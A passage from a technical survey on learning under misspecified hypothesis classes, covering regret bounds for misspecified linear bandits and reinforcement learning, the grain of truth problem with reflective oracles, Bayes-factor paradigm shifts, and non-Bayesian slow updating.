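The dogmatic prior is hard to rule out, even though it corresponds to a contrived programming language. AIXI's prior depends on the choice of language because environments with shorter programs get more weight. Leike and Hutter consider excluding languages that are hard to translate into or from an ordinary one. But running ordinary programs in the dogmatic language takes only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, or 4 for ε = 0.1. Translating in the other direction takes little more than a description of π and ε, which is short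 if π is simple. The restriction also doesn't settle which language counts as ordinary.

Leike and Hutter note that the problem extends beyond AIXI to any Bayesian agent whose environments respond to its actions, if its prior can have arbitrary weights. One exception is an agent that becomes ever more far-sighted and considers only Markov decision processes in which it can always return to every state. No mistake is permanent in these environments, so the agent's hypotheses don't include a threat of endless punishment.

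Adding exploration can free an agent from a dogmatic prior. Lattimore's 2013 algorithm BayesExp explores enough that the average gap between its value and the best achievable value goes to zero in every computable environment, whatever the prior. But the best achievable value depends on what the agent has already done, so an agent caught in a trap where every policy earns almost nothing meets this standard easily. BayesExp also has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. This exploration corrects the agent's mistake if the hell its prior predicts is imaginary, but takes the agent there if it is real.

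## How much loss is unavoidable when the class is wrong?

Many of the agents discussed so far would have earned more reward with a better learning algorithm, but some losses are unavoidable with any algorithm. Theorists have measured these losses most precisely in *linear bandits*, where each action has d known numbers, called features. The agent assumes that an action's expected reward is a₁θ₁ + … + a_dθ_d, where the a's are the action's features and the θ's are unknown weights. This lets it estimate the rewards of actions it has never tried. The class is misspecified when no choice of weights gives every action's true expected reward, and ε is the largest error in any action's expected reward under the best choice of weights.

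A loss of 2ε per round can be unavoidable. Suppose there are far more actions than rounds, and every action earns 0.49 on average except one, which earns 0.51. A formula that predicts 0.5 for every action is off by ε = 0.01. If the features don't indicate which action is better, the agent will probably never find it and will lose 0.02, or 2ε, in nearly every round.

### One misdescribed action

A large error about a single action can do more harm. On truly linear problems, the best possible regret over T rounds is of order d√T. Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) proved in *Misspecified Linear Bandits* that any algorithm achieving this rate has regret proportional to T on some problem where the linear formula is wrong about one action.

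Suppose there are 1,001 actions and a million rounds. One action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and the others do so with probability 0.1, as the formula predicts. An algorithm that exploits linearity might have a regret of at most 2,000. Each try of a poor action adds 0.4 to the regret, so the algorithm would try poor actions at most 5,000 times on average. There are 1,000 poor actions, so it would try at least one of them no more than five times on average.

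Now raise that action's probability of paying to 0.9. The agent can discover the change only by trying the action, and a few unlucky tries would look the same as before. So there is some probability, which doesn't depend on T, that the agent continues to neglect the action and loses 0.4 in nearly every round. For longer horizons, the argument uses more actions, in proportion to √T, so that one of them always gets only a few tries. (The published proof treats both gaps in reward as about 1, which rewards between 0 and 1 don't allow, but fixed gaps of 0.4 work too.)

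The theorem proves that regret grows linearly in T, but the constant in the proof can be very small. The loss also comes from relying on the features. UCB, a standard algorithm that estimates each action separately without using the features, has regret of order √(NT) with N actions. In this example that is about 32,000, or 0.03 per round, before constants and logarithms.

Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a linear model to user ratings from a Yahoo dataset, which they grouped into 500 actions. The average error was 0.15 and the largest was 0.67, compared with an average reward of 1.13, so errors in practice can be much larger than 0.01.

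### Where the factor of √d comes from

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, assume that the formula is off by at most ε for every action. Apart from constants and logarithms, they prove a regret bound of

d√T + ε√d · T

The first term comes from learning the weights, and the second comes from misspecification. For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, the second term is 0.1 per round. The first is 100/√T per round, which falls to 0.1 after a million rounds. After that, misspecification accounts for most of the bound.

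The factor of √d arises because small errors about the actions the agent tries can add up in its estimate for another action. Suppose the agent tries 100 actions. Each has a different feature equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, and each gives a reward 0.01 higher than the best linear formula predicts. The agent then overestimates every weight by 0.01. If another action has all 100 features equal to 0.1, the agent overestimates its reward by 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1, which is √100 = 10 times the formula's error.

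A poor choice of actions to try could make the error even larger. The agent's estimate for an action is a weighted sum of measured rewards, so misspecification shifts the estimate by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A 1960 theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz implies that the agent can choose its trials so that this sum is never much above √d. Lattimore and colleagues use a version that limits the sum to √(2d) and requires trying at most 4d ln ln d + 16 different actions. For d = 100 this is about 630, however many actions there are. If rewards have no noise, the agent can then pick the action with the highest estimate and lose at most 2ε(1 + √(2d)), or 0.30 in this example.

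With noisy rewards, their algorithm works in phases. In each phase it spreads its tries over such a set of actions, discards those that look clearly worse than the best, and doubles the number of tries for the next phase. It doesn't need to know ε, but in any phase it may discard the best remaining action and keep one that is worse by order ε√d. This multiplies the misspecification term by log T, a factor that Lattimore and colleagues can remove if ε is known.

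To show that the agent can't do much better, they adapt an argument from reinforcement learning. In many dimensions there is room for a huge number of vectors of length 1 that are nearly at right angles to each other. Let these be the actions' features, and let one action pay δ and all the others nothing. If the weights are δ times the paying action's features, the formula predicts δ for that action and almost nothing for the others. It is therefore off by at most ε if the angles are close enough to right angles. But every other action pays exactly zero, which tells the agent nothing about where the prize is. The expected number of tries needed to guarantee finding the prize is at least

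½ · exp( (d − 1)/8 · (ε/δ)² )

With d = 1,001 features, ε = 0.01 and a prize of 0.02, the formula requires about 19 trillion tries. If the agent accepts a loss of up to 2ε(1 + √(2d)), or about 0.91, fewer than 8,000 tries are enough. Because of their constants, the theorems don't settle how many tries the agent needs over a wide range between these two losses. With only 100 features, the formula requires 11 tries to find a prize of 0.02, so the argument adds nothing to the simple lower limit of 2ε.

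The amplification also depends on the features. Suppose the agent tries q actions, and let λ be the largest value a linear function of the features can take on any action if it stays between −1 and 1 on those q. Lattimore and colleagues show that, for the best choice of q actions, the smallest error the agent can guarantee for every action's reward is roughly between ε(1 + λ) and ε(1 + 2λ).

Ordinary regression has no factor of √d, and its average squared error after n observations is of order d/n + ε². A regression model predicts cases drawn from the same distribution as its data, whereas a bandit agent picks the action with the highest estimated reward, which may be a bad overestimate.

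### Reinforcement learning with good features

The argument about hidden prizes comes from Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*. Their environment is a binary tree with L levels, in which the agent goes left or right at each step and only one final state has a reward, of 1. The features of different states are nearly at right angles. For every policy, a linear function of the features predicts the value of each action to within ε. Even so, an algorithm that finds a policy within ½ of the best with probability 0.9 needs a number of attempts of at least the order of

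min( number of states, 2^L, exp(dε²/16) )

This holds even if the agent knows everything about the tree except where the reward is. A tree with 20 levels has about a million states. For ε = 0.1, about 22,000 features are enough to make the last quantity as large as 2²⁰, so the agent has to search a large part of the tree.

Lattimore and colleagues also prove a positive result for reinforcement learning. If the agent can start a simulator from any state and action, and the features approximate the action values of every policy to within ε, then the agent can find a policy whose value is within a constant times ε√d/(1 − γ)² of the best. The number of samples it needs grows only in proportion to d.

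The two results are compatible because they concern different levels of loss. In the tree with 22,000 features, ε√d is about 15, so a guarantee of coming within ε√d of the best policy is worthless when the total reward is at most 1. Du and colleagues show that in this case the agent can't get within ½ with few samples. When ε√d is well below 1, their lower bound becomes trivial and the positive result can be useful. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023) describes the same contrast, with exponentially many samples needed for a loss of order ε but only polynomially many for a loss of order ε√d.

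The positive result still requires very accurate features over long horizons. Suppose γ = 0.99, rewards are between 0 and 1, there are 100 features, and the unknown constant is 1. The bound then reaches the maximum possible loss of 100 when ε is 0.001. For the bound to be informative, the features must therefore predict values that can be as high as 100 to within less than 0.001.

Du and colleagues prove the same lower bound for agents that learn a model of the transitions, if the model's probability for each next state may be off by ε. With a million possible next states, these tiny errors can add up to a large total variation distance. If the model is close to the truth in total variation, some algorithms need only polynomially many samples.

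Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020) do not need a simulator in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*. They measure misspecification by applying the Bellman operator to a linear function and finding how far the result is from the nearest linear function. In their regret bound, this error is again multiplied by √d, and they prove a matching lower bound. But their algorithm must solve a large optimization problem in each episode, and they leave open whether a computer can do this efficiently.

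### When the loss stops growing

As in Banerjee and Gopalan's examples, an error in the estimates matters only if it changes which action looks best. Suppose the best action is always better than any other by at least Δ. In *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) show that if ε is below a threshold of order Δ/√d, total regret can stay below a bound of order d²/Δ with high probability for any number of rounds. For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, Δ must exceed about 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

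The LinUCB algorithm fits its weights to all its data, so the effect misspecification can have on its confidence range grows with the square root of the number of observations. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, DS-OFUL, learns only from actions whose estimated rewards are still uncertain. It uses a limited number of these observations, so the effect stops growing. DS-OFUL needs the gap as an input, but an older algorithm, SupLinUCB, does something similar at several levels of precision and gets the same kind of guarantee without that input.

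Zhang and colleagues prove that, above a threshold of the same order, there are problems on which any algorithm loses about Δ per round until the number of rounds is comparable to the number of actions. After that, regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, but it is also proportional to the number of actions, so the features don't help. With finitely many actions, the loss therefore need not grow in proportion to time forever, because the agent can eventually try them all.

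In a simulation with 16 features, 100 actions, ε = 0.02 and a gap of about 0.18, DS-OFUL's average regret after 10,000 rounds was 236, compared with 405 for an algorithm that used all the data. DS-OFUL had no regret in the last 1,000 rounds. This is better than the theorem guarantees, because with its actual constants it applies here only if ε is below about 0.00007. The paper also reports a test on telling cats from dogs, using only images for which a linear formula was nearly right. At ε = 0.01, this left 1,886 of the 12,500 cat images, so the test is weak evidence of how well linear formulas describe real data.

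Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, change the definition of misspecification instead. If f₀(x) is the true expected reward of action x, f* is the highest reward, and f is the linear formula, they require

|f(x) − f₀(x)| ≤ ρ · (f* − f₀(x))

Under *gap-adjusted misspecification*, the formula must be exactly right about the best action, but its error on any other action can be up to a fraction ρ < 1 of how much worse that action is. The errors in the agent's data therefore shrink as it chooses better actions. If the agent loses r in a round by not choosing the best action, the loss estimated from the formula is at least (1 − ρ)r, so the true loss is at most 1/(1 − ρ) times the estimated loss.

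With this definition, LinUCB's regret grows like √T, apart from logarithms, when ρ is below a threshold of order 1/(d√log T). (The paper's introduction leaves out the d.) *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gets the same growth with a phased algorithm for any ρ up to 1/(16√d), a limit that doesn't depend on T. If the gap between the best action and the rest is also fixed, regret grows like log T.

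| Condition on the error | Example with d = 100 | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|
| At most ε for every action | ε = 0.01 | About 0.1 per round |
| ε below order Δ/√d | ε = 0.01 and Δ above about 0.1 | Bounded, with high probability |
| Gap-adjusted, ρ below order 1/(d√log T), LinUCB | ρ below about 0.0004 for a million rounds | Order √T |
| Gap-adjusted, ρ ≤ 1/(16√d), phased algorithm | ρ ≤ 0.00625 | Order √T |

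The table ignores logarithms in the regret, and the LinUCB example sets the bounds on features, weights and noise to 1. With 100 features and rewards that differ by at most 1, even the weaker gap-adjusted condition limits errors to 0.00625, less than the ε of 0.01 in the first row. The condition has an advantage because it makes errors vanish near the best action, not because it allows large errors elsewhere. Liu, Yin and Wang conjecture that some algorithm has regret of order √T for every ρ below 1, which would allow much larger errors.

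### A coefficient for general classes

Linear bandits are only one kind of problem. Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, introduced a quantity that measures the difficulty of a general class of models, the *decision-estimation coefficient*. Let M̂ be the agent's current prediction, such as its mixture, and let M(π) be the distribution of what the agent sees and earns in a round if it follows policy π in model M. For a number λ > 0, the coefficient is

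dec(λ) = min over p, max over M, of E [ V(π_M, M) − V(π, M) − λ · H²(M(π), M̂(π)) ]

The agent draws π from a distribution p over policies, and M ranges over the hypothesis class. π_M is the best policy in M, so the first two terms give the agent's regret if M is true. The last term subtracts λ times the squared Hellinger distance between what M and M̂ predict. The coefficient is small when the agent can act so that any model in which it would have high regret also predicts noticeably different data from M̂, because the agent then learns something whenever it does badly.

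If the true environment is in the class, it is one of the models in the maximum. The agent's expected regret in each round is then at most dec(λ) plus λ times the squared distance between its prediction and the truth. With N equally weighted models, the mixture's total KL divergence from the truth is at most ln N, and the squared Hellinger distance is at most half the KL divergence. Over T rounds this gives

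regret ≤ T · dec(λ) + ½λ ln N

where dec(λ) is the largest coefficient for any mixture M̂. For linear bandits it is of order d/λ, and the best choice of λ gives regret of order √(dT ln N). Foster and colleagues also prove lower bounds based on a version of the coefficient that considers only models near M̂.

Hellinger distance suits this purpose because the agent needs roughly 1/H² observations to tell two models apart. For the two-headed coin and the coin that lands tails once in 1,000 tosses, 1/H² is about 2,000, and it takes about 1,000 tosses to see a tail. An estimate based on the KL divergence, which is infinite here, would be a single toss, and one based on the inverse square of the total variation distance would be a million.

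The guarantee requires the true environment to be in the class, and it can fail completely otherwise. Once the original coin agent is nearly certain of 0.6, its prediction M̂ is close to the 0.6 model. Staking has no regret in that model, and for λ = 10 the penalty for M̂'s distance from the 0.3 model outweighs any regret there. The coefficient is therefore essentially zero, but the agent still loses 0.05 per round.

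The proof can still give a weaker bound if some model in the class is close to the truth. Suppose its KL divergence from the truth is at most κ per round under every policy, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Replacing the truth with this model changes the regret by at most √(2κ) per round, by Pinsker's inequality. The mixture's prediction error also has to include the model's own divergence. Using the triangle inequality for Hellinger distance, we get

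regret ≤ T · ( dec(λ) + √(2κ) + 2λκ ) + λ ln N

For linear bandits with rewards of 0 or 1 and probabilities near ½, an error of ε gives κ of about 2ε². If dec(λ) is d/λ, the best fixed λ makes the loss per round about 4ε√d + 2ε in the long run. The factor of √d appears again, this time because the agent must balance the cost of exploring d directions against the misspecification in its data. (Appel and Kosoy have a version of the coefficient for hypotheses that are sets of environments.)

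### Copying long sequences

An agent that learns by imitation doesn't explore, but misspecification can still make its errors grow with the length of the task. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study this in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. Their learner sees sequences of L tokens, such as words or an expert's actions, and has to produce new sequences with a similar distribution. The usual method, next-token prediction, chooses the model whose predictions of each next token have the lowest total logarithmic loss. Behaviour cloning, a common form of imitation learning, applies this method to an expert's actions.

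Suppose sequences have 1,000 tokens, and one in 1,000 begins with a rare opening. Model A is exactly right except after that opening, where it loses an extra 1 nat on each token. Its expected excess loss is about 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 nat per sequence. Model B is right after the rare opening but loses an extra 0.0009 nats on each token of ordinary sequences, or about 0.9 nats per sequence. Minimizing expected next-token loss therefore selects B.

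A is much better at producing whole sequences. Its squared Hellinger distance from the truth is at most 0.001, because only one sequence in 1,000 is affected. B's squared distance is about 0.2, because small errors in every token add up to a noticeable difference in nearly every sequence. If each sequence earns a total reward between 0 and 1, a copy that uses A loses at most 0.001, while one that uses B could lose about half the reward.

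Rohatgi and colleagues ask by what factor C the learner's squared Hellinger distance must exceed that of the best model in the class, once it has enough data. Their answer depends on the method and on how much computation it may use:

- With unlimited computation, C can be a constant that doesn't depend on the length of the sequences.
- A robust form of next-token prediction brings C down to about L, apart from logarithms, but no objective of this type can do better in general.
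- For models that predict each token from a linear function of known features, no efficient algorithm can keep C from growing almost as fast as some power of L, assuming that certain computational problems are hard. If there are only two possible tokens, an algorithm can improve on a factor of L by using more computation, though still less than exponential time.

The data therefore contain enough information to find a model nearly as good as the best one in the class, even for long sequences, but computation is the obstacle to finding it. In the bandit with a hidden prize, the agent instead lacks the data it needs, and no amount of computation can replace them.

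## Can the agent enlarge or replace its hypothesis class?

So far the agent has kept the hypotheses it started with. It could instead start with a class so large that it probably contains the truth, or start with a small class and replace it when another fits the data better.

### Why all computable environments are not enough

AIXI's hypothesis class contains every computable environment, but a world with a second AIXI in it is not computable. Suppose a program could compute the predictions of a mixture M that gives positive weight to every computable sequence of bits. Another program could then output, at each step, the bit to which M gives the lower probability, and M would incur at least n bits of logarithmic loss in n steps. But this sequence is computable, so it has some positive weight w in M, and the mixture bound limits M's total loss on it to log₂(1/w) bits, however large n is.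 This contradiction shows that no program computes M's predictions. An agent that plans with such a mixture is in general not computable either, so worlds that contain it fall outside a class of computable environments.

Adding AIXI to the class doesn't solve the problem, because the best agent for the larger class may fall outside that class too. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) suspected that this happens with most classes, perhaps all. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class that contains the best policies for agents who reason over it, and Hutter thought a satisfactory solution should deserve a Nobel prize or a Turing award. There are trivial solutions, such as having each player consider only one strategy for the others, with these strategies forming a Nash equilibrium. Every player's hypothesis is then true, but the players have nothing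 to learn.

### A program that can ask about itself

Leike and colleagues solve the problem with a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015. A program can query the oracle about whether some program, possibly itself, outputs 1 on a given input with a probability above p. The oracle must return yes if that probability is above p and no if the probability of a 0 is above 1 − p. If the probability of a 1 is exactly p, the oracle may return a random answer.

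Consider a program that asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above ½, and then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle says yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below ½, the program would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to say yes every time, making q = 1. If q were above ½, the oracle would have to say no every time, making q = 0. Only q = ½ is consistent. The same reasoning applies to the program designed to defeat the mixture. It can still output whichever bit the mixture considers less likely, but once the mixture has learned that it does this, the only consistent oracle answers make the two bits about equally likely, and no predictor can do better than even odds.

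The class then consists of every environment that a randomizing program can compute with the oracle's help. Some programs never halt on some inputs, so their probabilities add up to less than 1. Leike and colleagues assign the missing probability by searching for the value of p at which the oracle's answer changes. They prove that the mixture over the class can also be computed with the oracle, and so belongs to the class.

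The agent's best policy must belong to the class as well. To choose between actions α and β, the agent takes a program that outputs 1 with probability

½ · (1 + V(α) − V(β))

where V is the highest expected reward after each action, on a scale from 0 to 1. It asks the oracle whether this probability is above ½, and chooses α if the answer is yes. An ordinary program can get stuck here, because it may never find out whether two values are equal or just very close. The oracle answers anyway, at random if the values are equal, and in that case either action is best. A computable game that includes other agents of this kind is therefore also in the class.

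No program can compute the oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues construct one whose answers converge to it. The program lists all possible queries. At stage k it assigns each of the first k queries a probability of yes, chosen from the multiples of 1/2ᵏ, and runs the programs in those queries for k steps to check that the choices are consistent so far. It then refines the choices, and goes back a stage if no consistent refinement exists. Each stage has finitely many options, so the program returns to it only finitely often and the answers eventually settle. But nobody can tell when an answer has settled, and stage 10 already has about 10³⁰ combinations of choices. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, call such a quantity *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can approximate it to any precision,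 but there is no general way to tell what precision the program has reached.

### What happens when such agents meet

Suppose both players in matching pennies know the game and can use the oracle to predict each other. If the player who wants the coins to match chose heads more than half the time, the other would always choose tails, and the first would then prefer tails too. The oracle's answers are consistent only if both players choose heads or tails with equal probability, which is the Nash equilibrium. Leike and colleagues prove that mutually optimal policies of this kind exist in every computable game and are optimal even after histories that never occur.

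Agents that have to learn about each other get weaker guarantees. When agents don't know the game, dogmatic priors can stop Bayesian agents from ever playing well. Leike and colleagues show that if the agents use Thompson sampling instead, the probability that each agent's policy is within ε of the best reply to the others goes to one in any computable game. As with BayesExp, the guarantee disregards early mistakes, even if their effects are permanent. The agents also don't learn what would have happened after histories they never see.

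Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the 2016 paper's three authors, say that paper did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. In that problem, Bayesian players know the game and have to learn only each other's strategies. The 2025 paper by Wyeth and colleagues supplies the proof and separates two versions of the grain of truth. When the game is known, the only requirement is that each player's mixture must not rule out anything that can happen, which is the condition for merging. When the game is unknown, the mixture must give the true environment positive weight, and the class must contain the Thompson sampling policy. The strategies in both cases are limit-computable.

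These agents still treat their own policy as separate from the world. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, and the agent predicts its own actions along with its observations. Reflective oracles again provide the grain of truth. Simpler universes get more weight, and a universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two different agents. The agent's own choices therefore become evidence about the choices of others.

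This changes what the agent does in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. An agent that expects the other player to match its choice with probability q expects 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from defecting, so it cooperates if q is above 5/7. An agent that considers the two choices independent always defects. The paper proves that its agents converge to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each responds almost optimally to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. Their predictions converge only for what actually happens, so an agent could still be wrong about what a different choice would have led to.

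### What the larger classes leave out

An agent with a finite computer can only approximate these classes, and the theorems don't guarantee that the approximate class has a grain of truth. The argument from size therefore still applies to all of them.

There are also environments that no program can describe. Hutter gives the example of a sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before it, while the remaining bits follow no computable rule. Coin flips in those places would cause no problem, because their distribution is computable. A child would soon predict the repeated bits, but in 2009 Hutter didn't know whether the mixture over all computable sources would. The class used by Leike and colleagues also doesn't describe the dealer who studies the coin agent's policy before choosing a coin, because its environments respond to actions and not to policies.

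It would be more practical for an agent with a small class to add hypotheses when it needs them. Hutter points out that this doesn't fit the Bayesian scheme, which requires the agent to choose its class before it sees the data. For example, astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein explained it with general relativity. A Bayesian who adds the theory afterwards has to decide what prior weight it would have had, and whether the old observations count in its favour, since somebody could have built the theory to fit them.

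### Noticing that the class is wrong

Bayes' rule also doesn't indicate when the agent needs a new hypothesis. If every model in the class predicts badly, the mixture assigns the data a tiny probability, but Bayes' rule divides by that probability, which removes the evidence of failure from the posterior.

The agent can look for that evidence separately, by comparing its observations with its predictions. A coin agent that is certain of 0.6 expects 60 per cent heads. If the coin is fair, the shortfall in heads typically reaches three standard deviations after about 220 flips. Ba (2021), in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, notes that Cho and Kasa (2015) studied agents who run such checks. A check can show the agent that something is wrong, but it doesn't provide a better hypothesis class.

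Ba instead considers an agent that compares its class with a rival, which may also be wrong. The agent learns and acts as an ordinary Bayesian within the class it is using. It also computes the *Bayes factor*, the probability that the rival's mixture gives to the data so far divided by the probability that its own mixture gives. It switches to the rival if this ratio exceeds a fixed threshold greater than 1, and may later switch back. Unlike an agent with a prior over both classes, it ignores the rival's predictions when it acts until it switches.

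For the coin agent and a rival that contains only the bias of 0.5, the Bayes factor typically grows like 2 · exp(0.0204t) after t flips. The factor of 2 appears because the agent gave 0.6 only half its prior weight. With a threshold of 100, the agent switches after roughly 190 flips.

A high threshold makes an agent unlikely to abandon a true hypothesis by chance. If the agent's class contains only the true hypothesis, the Bayes factor of a fixed rival is a martingale that starts at 1, so it has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100. With five rivals, the chance that any of them reaches 100 is at most 5 per cent. This protection disappears if the number of rivals is unlimited. Seven flips of a fair coin can land in 128 ways, and if each sequence has a rival that gives it a probability close to 1, one rival will always end up with a Bayes factor of almost 128 against the fair coin.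 Ba finds that overfitting can make an agent abandon even the true model, unless the agent limits the number of rivals and sets the threshold high enough for that number.

### Wrong classes that no rival can displace

Ba says that a class *persists* against a rival if an agent that starts with it has a positive probability of eventually using it for ever. Some wrong classes can persist against every possible rival, including the truth. This is the case exactly when the class has an equilibrium in which its predictions match the true distribution on-path, and an agent that used only this class would have a positive probability of settling there. (Ba calls this equilibrium self-confirming even if the class excludes the truth.)

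The overconfident worker's class has such an equilibrium. At an effort of 0.618, a return of 0.618 predicts the distribution of output exactly. Suppose the worker gives this return a prior weight of 0.9 and keeps its effort at 0.618. Its mixture then assigns every record of outputs at least 0.9 times the true probability density. The likelihood of a rival that contains only the truth can therefore never be more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times the mixture's, however much data the worker collects. Any other rival can get ahead only by chance, as it would against the truth itself.

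If the worker initially gives the return of 0.618 a weight of only 0.01, it predicts worse while it is learning, and the truth's lead typically grows to 100 or more before levelling off. Ba proves more generally that a class with a more diffuse prior always has some rival that is certain to displace it.

Experiments would also expose the worker's mistake. If it tried efforts of 0 and 2 equally often, a correct rival would gain 0.05 nats per round, enough for a lead of 100 to 1 after about 90 rounds. But under its own hypothesis class, the worker has no reason to try these efforts. The monopolist does occasionally charge the high price, and a single such period typically favours the true demand line by more than 50,000 to 1. This test would therefore remove the monopolist's class and keep the worker's, even though the worker's mistake reduces its payoff by a larger proportion.

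Ba also finds that overconfidence is more likely to persist than underconfidence. The overconfident worker's estimate of the return, (1 + a)/(2 + a), rises with its effort a, and a higher estimate makes it work harder. If effort comes in steps, some step therefore always leads to an estimate at which that same step is best. A worker who believes its ability is 0.5 instead estimates (1 + a)/(0.5 + a), which falls as effort rises. If it can choose an effort of 1 or 1.6, choosing 1 leads to an estimate of 1.33, at which 1.6 looks better, while choosing 1.6 leads to an estimate of 1.24, at which 1 looks better. The worker keeps switching between them, no single return fits the averages at both efforts, and a correct rival reaches a lead of 100 to 1 after about 1,600 rounds.

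Missing data has a similar effect in Ba's study of investors. Extreme pessimists stay out of the stock market, so they see nothing that contradicts their beliefs, whereas extreme optimists trade and gradually learn what the market is like.

A wrong class that can persist against all rivals that differ from it only slightly can persist against all rivals, because if its predictions were imperfect, a slightly different rival could fit better by mixing in a little of the truth. Persistence is easier when the rivals must belong to the same family, for example when a seller who assumes that demand is a straight line compares it only with other straight lines.

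### Selection by reward

The selection of a hypothesis class can depend on reward as well as fit. Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) study a large population whose members learn from their predecessors' data. At a Berk-Nash equilibrium, a few members enlarge their hypothesis classes by adding models, and classes that lead to more rewarding actions become more common.

Enlarging the hypothesis class can remove an error that a test of fit would not reveal. Suppose a few workers see the usual data from an effort of 0.618, but also consider that ability and the return might both be 1. This explanation and their original one both fit the data perfectly. A worker who gives them equal weight expects a return of 0.809 and so chooses an effort of 0.809, which earns 1.48 a round instead of 1.43. The new effort also produces data that distinguish the two explanations.

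When reward depends only on an agent's own action and the environment, the correct class can't lose this contest. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) shows that it can lose when agents play games against each other. In the paper's main example, two firms each choose a quantity, and the price falls as their total output rises. Let the price minus the production cost per unit be 12 minus the total quantity, plus noise. Two firms that know this slope produce 4 units each and earn 16 each.

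Suppose a few firms are instead certain that the price falls by only 0.5 per unit, and estimate the rest of the demand curve from prices. Such a firm produces 6 units, and its opponent, recognizing what kind of firm it faces, cuts back to 3. The mistaken firm then earns 18 and its opponent earns 9. Most correct firms still meet each other and earn 16, so the mistaken firms do better. Their estimates also fit the prices they see exactly, so a test of fit wouldn't remove them. The mistake works as a commitment to high output, which benefits a firm only while others accommodate it. If every firm made the mistake, each would produce 4.8 units and earn 11.52.

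The advantage disappears if firms can't tell which kind of opponent they face. It also requires the mistaken class to exclude something that the correct class allows. A firm that considers the true slope and every slope near it can come to the same beliefs as its correct opponents and earn the same.

Players whose hypothesis class is wrong but contains several models can sometimes earn more than players with the correct class, even when players with a single wrong belief cannot. He and Libgober give an example with two possible games, equally likely, in which players with the correct class average 0.35. Players with any fixed belief about the game average at most 0.325 in their worst equilibrium. But players who wrongly think that results depend only on their own action, and learn from data which action works best, average 0.40. They make the most profitable commitment in each game because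 their data lead them to a different wrong belief in each.

Whether a wrong hypothesis class helps or hurts an agent can also depend on how many others share it. He and Libgober describe a game in which two players each invest 1 or 2 units. For some parameter values, both earn 2 if both invest 1, and both earn 2.5 if both invest 2. If they differ, the larger investor earns 0.5 and the smaller earns 3, so a player who knows the game always invests 1. Players with a certain wrong class overestimate how much their investments reinforce each other, and the overestimate grows as the two players invest less. When players with this class are rare, they invest 2 against correct players and earn 0.5. When they are common, they learn mostly from matches in which both invest 2, which makes the overestimate smaller. They then earn 2.5 with each other but invest only 1 against a correct player, who earns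 2.

### Slow updating towards a mixture

An agent can also get more out of the class it already has. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, study an agent that moves only part of the way towards the Bayesian posterior after each observation:

new belief = (1 − γₜ) · old belief + γₜ · Bayesian update of the old belief

The fraction γₜ shrinks over time, for instance as 1/t. With finitely many models and independent observations, the agent's predictions converge with probability one to the closest *mixture* of the models, whereas the Bayesian's converge to the closest single model, provided one model is closer than all the others.

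For the fair coin and the models 0.3 and 0.6, the closest mixture gives the 0.6 model weight 2/3 and predicts heads with probability exactly 0.5. The slow learner therefore values a stake at 0.5 and keeps its 0.55, which is the best policy. A Bayesian with the same two hypotheses ends up staking forever.

The reason lies in the average step. If M is the current mixture, the expected change in the weight w(ν) of model ν is

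γₜ · w(ν) · ( E[ν(x) / M(x)] − 1 )

with the expectation under the true distribution. The expected ratio is also the rate at which M's expected log-probability for the data rises as ν gains weight. The average step therefore improves the mixture's predictions, and small enough steps let the random part average out. If γ stays constant, belief never settles, but for small γ it spends most of its time near the best mixture. Raising likelihoods to a power, as SafeBayes does, also slows learning, but belief still goes to the closest single model.

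Bervoets and colleagues illustrate their result with an agent who believes that diet and sleep affect health independently, when in fact diet also affects sleep. Suppose that in one of the agent's models people eat well and sleep well independently, each with probability 0.9, and that in another each probability is 0.1. An equal mixture predicts that 41 per cent of people do both and 41 per cent do neither, a strong correlation that neither model contains. If these are the true frequencies, the slow learner comes to predict them, while a Bayesian never settles on a mixture of the two models.

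The theorem is about predicting data that the agent's actions don't influence, so Bervoets and colleagues claim too much when they say that the agent thereby converges to the correct causal model. Among people who eat well, the mixture correctly predicts that 82 per cent will sleep well. But diet has no effect on sleep in either model, so if the agent considers putting everybody on a good diet, it predicts that only 50 per cent will sleep well. When the agent's actions don't influence the data, counting outcomes would also work, as Bervoets and colleagues acknowledge, though counting is of little use to an agent that gets only one observation.

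Predicting well can also keep an agent from settling on the right hypothesis. Suppose there are two possible states, and a signal appears two thirds of the time in the true one. The agent thinks it appears nine times in ten in the true state and one time in ten in the other. A Bayesian becomes certain of the true state, but the slow learner's belief in it stops at 17/24, where the mixture matches the signal's frequency. If the agent swaps the two probabilities, the Bayesian becomes certain of the wrong state, while the slow learner still gives the true state a weight of 7/24.

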